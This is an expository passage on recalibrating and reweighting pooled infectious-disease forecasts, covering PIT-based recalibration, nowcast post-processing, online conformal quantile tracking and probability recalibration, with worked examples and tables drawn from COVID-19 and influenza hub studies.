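Adaptive weighting raised coverage from 76% to about 90%, mostly because each value was drawn from a randomly chosen model. This is in effect a linear pool, which widens when models disagree. In the researchers' sensitivity check, intervals from this method contained 91.2% of outcomes with $\varepsilon=1$, where epsilon-greedy picks every model at random and ignores past errors. They contained 86.4% with $\varepsilon=0.1$, where past errors count heavily. The best WIS, at $\varepsilon=0.5$, was about 3% lower than with random picks. In this experiment, weighting by past accuracy improved the score slightly, but heavier weights narrowed the intervals and lowered coverage.

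The test was also easier than real forecasting because Karami and colleagues used the final, corrected counts. They weighted the models by how closely each had fitted the days before the forecast, which is different from how well it predicted the days after.

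## Can pooled forecasts be recalibrated from their past errors?

Recalibration can bring a forecaster's average coverage close to nominal, but it helps much less at the start of a wave, when intervals most often miss the outcome. It shifts the pooled forecast's quantiles by an amount learned from past outcomes, without reweighting the pool's components. In the few tests on pandemic forecasts, it usually improved coverage and widened the intervals, but it did not always improve the score.

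### What widening costs

Suppose a hub's 95% intervals for a state's weekly deaths extend 40 deaths either side of the median and have contained 80% of past outcomes. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, an interval that contains 80% of them extends 1.28 standard deviations either side, so the standard deviation is about 31 deaths. A 95% interval must extend 1.96 standard deviations, or about 61 deaths, so recalibration multiplies the width of the hub's intervals by 1.53.

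| For a median of 100 deaths | Original interval | Widened interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 60–140 | 39–161 |
| Width | 80 | 122 |
| Coverage | 80% | 95% |
| Average penalty for misses | 118 | 24 |
| Average interval score | 198 | 146 |

The widened interval is much less sharp, but its average score is 26% better because observations fall outside it less often and by smaller margins. The improvement lasts only as long as future errors resemble past ones.

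A single multiplier can rarely correct real forecast errors. The US hub's intervals for deaths were too narrow only at the outer levels, while its intervals for cases were too low. Most methods therefore correct each quantile separately, which requires far more data because the correction for the 97.5% quantile depends on a few large errors.

### Correcting the whole distribution

The method of Rumack and colleagues starts from a forecaster's past PIT values. Let $G(p)$ be the share of those values at or below $p$. If the original forecast has cumulative distribution $F$, the recalibrated forecast is

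$$F^*(y)=G(F(y)).$$

In the example, the original forecast gave a 97.5% chance of 140 deaths or fewer, but only 90% of past outcomes fell at or below the forecast's 97.5% quantile. $G(0.975)$ is 0.90, so the recalibrated forecast gives 140 deaths or fewer a 90% chance. The recalibrated 97.5% quantile is 161 deaths, which was the 99.9% quantile of the original forecast. The highest quantile in hub files is 99%, so a hub using this method would have to guess that value.

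The researchers combined three estimates of $G$. One follows the past PIT values closely but needs many of them. Another fits a two-parameter beta distribution, which needs less data but can fit poorly in the extreme tails. The third makes no correction, which guards against overfitting to a short record. They chose the weights that gave the best logarithmic score on the training data.

The method was tested on 27 influenza forecasters over nine seasons, from 2010–11 to 2018–19, for ten US regions and the nation. Some forecasters predicted too low before the peak and too high after it, so the correction for each week used only forecasts made within three weeks of the same point in other seasons. Each correction therefore used 616 PIT values, from eight seasons, seven weeks and 11 locations.

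For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, recalibration improved the average logarithmic score of nearly every forecaster. It also made the PIT histograms almost flat for all but two forecasters, both of which performed worse than a uniform distribution. For forecasts of the season's start and peak, it improved the scores of only about three-quarters of the forecasters.

Rumack and colleagues also proved how much a forecaster can gain. If $g$ is the density of the PIT values, the expected improvement in the logarithmic score is

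$$\int_0^1 g(p)\log g(p)\,dp,$$

which is zero for a flat histogram and positive for any other. The observed gains matched this quantity almost one for one. The formula assumes that the PIT values have the same distribution in the training data as in the forecasts to be corrected.

These results are encouraging for influenza but hard to transfer to COVID-19. The test corrected each season's forecasts with data from all the other seasons, including later ones that a real-time forecaster would not have had. In 2020 there were no earlier COVID-19 seasons to learn from, and later waves did not arrive at the same time each year.

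### Before or after pooling?

A hub can correct each component forecast and then pool them, or pool first and correct the result. For the pooled influenza forecast, both orders beat the uncorrected pool, and pooling first did better. The improvement was about as large as the gain from making the forecast two days later. In theory, pooling first should work better for a linear pool, because pooling calibrated forecasts produces an underconfident forecast, and correcting the components beforehand can't fix that.

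The evidence on pools that average quantiles comes from German hospitalisation nowcasts, which estimate the final value of a recent count before all reports have arrived. Ribeiro Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, studied eight models that made daily nowcasts from November 2021 to April 2022. The models estimated how many cases registered in a seven-day period led to a hospital admission, counting reports that arrived up to 40 days later.

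Their correction rescales the part of each quantile that lies above the count already reported:

$$q^{\text{post}}_\tau=x+\phi_\tau\,(q_\tau-x).$$

Here $x$ is the reported count, $q_\tau$ is the original quantile at level $\tau$ and $\phi_\tau$ is the scaling factor. With a reported count of 5,000, an original 97.5% quantile of 8,000 and a factor of 1.2, the new quantile is 8,600. The researchers chose the factor that would have given the lowest pinball loss over at most the previous 90 days. The true counts for the latest 40 days were still unknown, so the researchers used the pooled forecast's current medians instead, which helped almost every model.

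Over the 81 days of the evaluation, the correction improved the WIS and coverage of almost all the individual models, most of which had been overconfident. The pooled nowcasts responded differently:

- Correcting before pooling and correcting after pooling gave similar results.
- Both made the intervals wider and brought their coverage closer to nominal.
- Both gave a worse WIS than the plain mean or median of the uncorrected models.

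Ribeiro Amaral and colleagues suggest that correcting all the models in the same way made them more alike, so pooling cancelled fewer of their errors. This can explain the loss in performance when the models are corrected before pooling. For correction after pooling, their other suggestion is more convincing. The uncorrected pool already had the best scores, which left little room for improvement, so errors in estimating the scaling factors could outweigh the benefit. The WIS penalizes overconfidence only mildly, which may also have contributed.

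The wider intervals could still suit a hospital that plans for the 97.5% quantile, even though their average score is worse. Eighty-one overlapping daily nowcasts from one winter are too few to tell whether that benefit outweighs the worse score. In the same study, weighting models in inverse proportion to their past errors gave slightly better coverage than the plain pool and about the same WIS. More elaborate weighting made the WIS worse.

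### Widening after a miss

Conformal prediction methods build intervals from past errors without assuming a particular distribution for them. The standard version requires past and future errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Epidemic forecasts violate this requirement because their errors grow during waves and shrink between them. Online versions drop the requirement and adjust the interval after every outcome.

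The simplest rule appears in the work of Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, who call it quantile tracking. For the upper end of an interval, it is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,(\text{miss}_t-\alpha).$$

The offset $\theta_t$ is added to the forecaster's own upper end in week $t$. The term $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the outcome was above the corrected end and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the share of misses allowed (0.025 for a 97.5% quantile), and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. With a learning rate of 100 deaths, a miss raises the offset by 97.5 deaths and a hit lowers it by 2.5. The lower end of the interval has its own offset.

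If the offset starts at zero, adding up all the steps gives

$$\theta_{T+1}=\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\text{miss}_t-\alpha).$$

The average miss rate therefore differs from $\alpha$ by exactly $\theta_{T+1}/(\eta T)$. Suppose no outcome is ever more than $b$ deaths from the forecaster's own upper end. Once the offset exceeds $b$, every outcome is a hit and the offset falls, so it can never get much larger than $b$. The same argument limits it from below, and the gap between the miss rate and $\alpha$ is at most

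$$\frac{b+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

This guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to defeat the method, but it is weak over the length of a pandemic. If $b$ is 1,000 deaths and the learning rate is 100, the gap after 100 weeks can be as large as 11 percentage points, so the 97.5% quantile could miss 13.5% of the time. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one point would take 1,100 weeks, or 21 years. A learning rate of 1,000 would reduce the largest possible gap after 100 weeks to two points, but each miss would then raise the upper end by 975 deaths.

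The guarantee also applies only to average coverage. A forecaster who gives an infinitely wide interval in 19 weeks out of 20 and an empty one in the twentieth achieves exactly 95% coverage with useless forecasts.

Adaptive conformal inference, an earlier online method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the nominal level instead of the interval's end. After enough misses, the level passes 100% and the interval becomes infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues ran it on electricity demand in the Australian state of New South Wales with two forecasting models. The method's 90% intervals contained 89.9% of outcomes, but with one of the models at least a tenth of the intervals were infinite. With that model, their own method's intervals contained 90.1% of outcomes and were on average 0.17 wide, on a scale where demand runs from 0 to 1.

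The full method adds two parts to quantile tracking. One corrects for the running total of excess misses, and the correction grows with that total. The other is a second forecasting model, a "scorecaster", which predicts the next error from any pattern left in the earlier ones. The method is named after the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers that engineers use to hold a temperature or speed steady.

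### Tests on the US hub's forecasts

Angelopoulos and colleagues used the full method to correct the 80% intervals of the hub's pooled forecasts of weekly deaths in California, made four weeks ahead from late 2020 to late 2022.

| California, 80% intervals | Hub's pooled forecast | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage over the whole period | 82% | 86% |
| Coverage in ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave | 20% | 70% |
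| Longest run of misses | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Mean width (deaths) | 625 | 858 |
| Median width (deaths) | 512 | 688 |

The correction moved average coverage further from 80% and widened the intervals by 37% on average, but it spread the misses more evenly. In ten weeks of the winter wave, when underestimates mattered most, the hub's intervals missed eight times and the corrected ones missed three times. A planner would probably accept some extra width for that, but the comparison does not include a score that weighs the added width against the improvement.

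The scorecaster made this possible by using recent errors, cases and deaths from all 50 states, so errors in other states could raise the forecast for California. Most of the hub's component models ignored the links between states, although the winter wave reached most states at similar times. The researchers report similar improvements for New York and Texas. However, they ran the test retrospectively and set several constants by rules of thumb. They also warn that a scorecaster makes intervals less stable when the errors contain no pattern to learn.

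A hub publishes 23 quantiles for deaths, and adjusting each one separately from its past errors makes them cross. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* reports that at least one pair of quantiles was in the wrong order 87% of the time on one-week-ahead death forecasts from the US hub. Sorting them afterwards can break the coverage guarantee, because the published quantiles are no longer the ones the method was adjusting.

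The method proposed there keeps two sets of offsets. The hidden set follows the update rule and may produce quantiles that cross. The method replaces each group of out-of-order quantiles with its average to get the published quantiles. The rule counts hits and misses against the published quantiles but applies the step to the hidden offsets, which preserves the guarantee.

In a test on 15 of the hub's death forecasters, the method reduced average calibration error for every forecaster at all four horizons, and almost to zero for most of them. The pinball loss stayed about the same or improved slightly, so widening or shifting the quantiles did little harm overall. This is better evidence than the California test because it covers 750 series at each horizon. But the researchers assessed calibration by average coverage over the whole record, which the rule is designed to correct, and left calibration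 conditional on the forecast to future work.

The mathematical guarantee alone was too weak to predict this success. For 23 quantiles and 100 weeks, the bound on the coverage error is at least 48 percentage points for forecasts one week ahead and exceeds 100 points for forecasts four weeks ahead, where outcomes arrive later.

A larger learning rate improves the guarantee for coverage but weakens the guarantee for pinball loss.

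The newest work uses past errors to guide the pooling itself. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Kim, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) re-pooled hospital admission forecasts from 18 models over 127 weeks, from December 2020 to June 2023. Each week, the method gives more weight to the models, quantile levels and count thresholds where the pool has done worse than a component model. The thresholds represent decisions that depend, for example, on whether admissions will exceed a hospital's capacity. The method aims to do nearly as well as the best component model on any proper score.

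The re-pooled forecasts had a lower pinball loss than the hub's pooled forecast at the state level, with the largest gains at longer horizons. For most comparisons, Kim and colleagues used the learning rate that worked best in hindsight, which makes the method look better than it would in real-time use. A rate fixed in advance by theory still did as well as or better than the hub's forecast at the national level. The lower loss does not show whether coverage improved.

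### Correcting the chance of a rise or fall

A hospital may care less about the exact number of cases than about whether it will rise. Chung and colleagues derived the probability of a rise from the hub's pooled case forecasts for 50 states and the District of Columbia, over 119 weeks from July 2020 to October 2022. The chance of a fall is the forecast probability that next week's count will be at or below this week's.

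Forecasts with good intervals can still give poor probabilities that a count will rise or fall. Suppose a count alternates between low and high values, and a forecaster issues the same distribution every week, covering both. The intervals have perfect average coverage, but the forecaster gives intermediate chances of a fall in weeks when a fall is certain.

The correction changes a probability $p$ to $p'$ by

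$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b.$$

If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 0, a 70% chance becomes 84%. The researchers compared three ways of updating $a$ and $b$, using the first 20 weeks to tune the methods and the remaining 99 to test them. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The cost comes from a hypothetical exercise in which an official chooses tight, mild or no restrictions based on the forecast.

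| Correction | Calibration error | Direction correct | Total cost of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 63.1% | 2,119 |
| Refitted to recent weeks only | 0.075 | 62.4% | 2,177 |
| Refitted to all past weeks | 0.041 | 60.6% | 2,196 |
| Adjusted gradually after each week | 0.033 | 65.2% | 2,050 |

Gradual adjustment nearly halved the calibration error and reduced the cost of decisions by 3%. Refitting to recent weeks gave worse results, probably because a short window is noisy and reflects a phase of the epidemic that may be about to end. Refitting to all past weeks improved calibration but led to the most costly decisions, because the probabilities became less informative about the direction.

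The study also reports a lower error, 0.022, from a version that updated the correction state by state in alphabetical order. In that version, outcomes from Alabama could correct the forecast for Wyoming in the same week, which a real forecaster could not have done. The weekly figures are therefore the fairer guide, but they cover only the direction of change and don't show that the same approach would repair the case intervals.

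### Corrections that arrive after the peak

Four-week forecasts most need correction, and their outcomes arrive latest. In the example below, a wave makes the upper end of a state's interval too low for six weeks in a row, and deaths then decline. The hub corrects this upper end, the 97.5% quantile, by quantile tracking with a learning rate of 100 deaths. The forecast for week 5 is the first it makes after seeing the miss in week 1.

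| Week of the outcome | Deaths | Outcome above the corrected quantile? | Deaths added to the quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Rising | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Rising | Yes | 97.5 |
| 6 | Peak | Yes | 195 |
| 7 | Falling | No | 292.5 |
| 8 | Falling | No | 390 |
| 9 | Falling | No | 487.5 |
| 10 | Falling | No | 585 |

The intervals are widest in week 10, four weeks after the peak. From then on, the quantile drops by only 2.5 deaths a week, so it would take 234 hits in a row, or four and a half years, to return to where it started. The long-run miss rate would then match its target exactly, with six misses in 240 weeks, although all six came in the same wave.

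A larger learning rate would make each correction bigger, but the first would come no sooner, and it would still take 39 hits to cancel one miss. Adding a fixed number of deaths also gives absurdly wide intervals once the wave is over, since 585 extra deaths may be ten times the weekly total in a quiet month. A percentage correction would scale with the count but would come just as late.

The California scorecaster partly avoided the delay by using the latest cases and deaths, which are available before the outcomes of the four-week forecasts. A hub could also learn a separate correction for each phase of a wave, as the influenza study did by matching weeks across seasons. For COVID-19, the hub would have to judge the phase as it happened and learn each correction from only a few waves.
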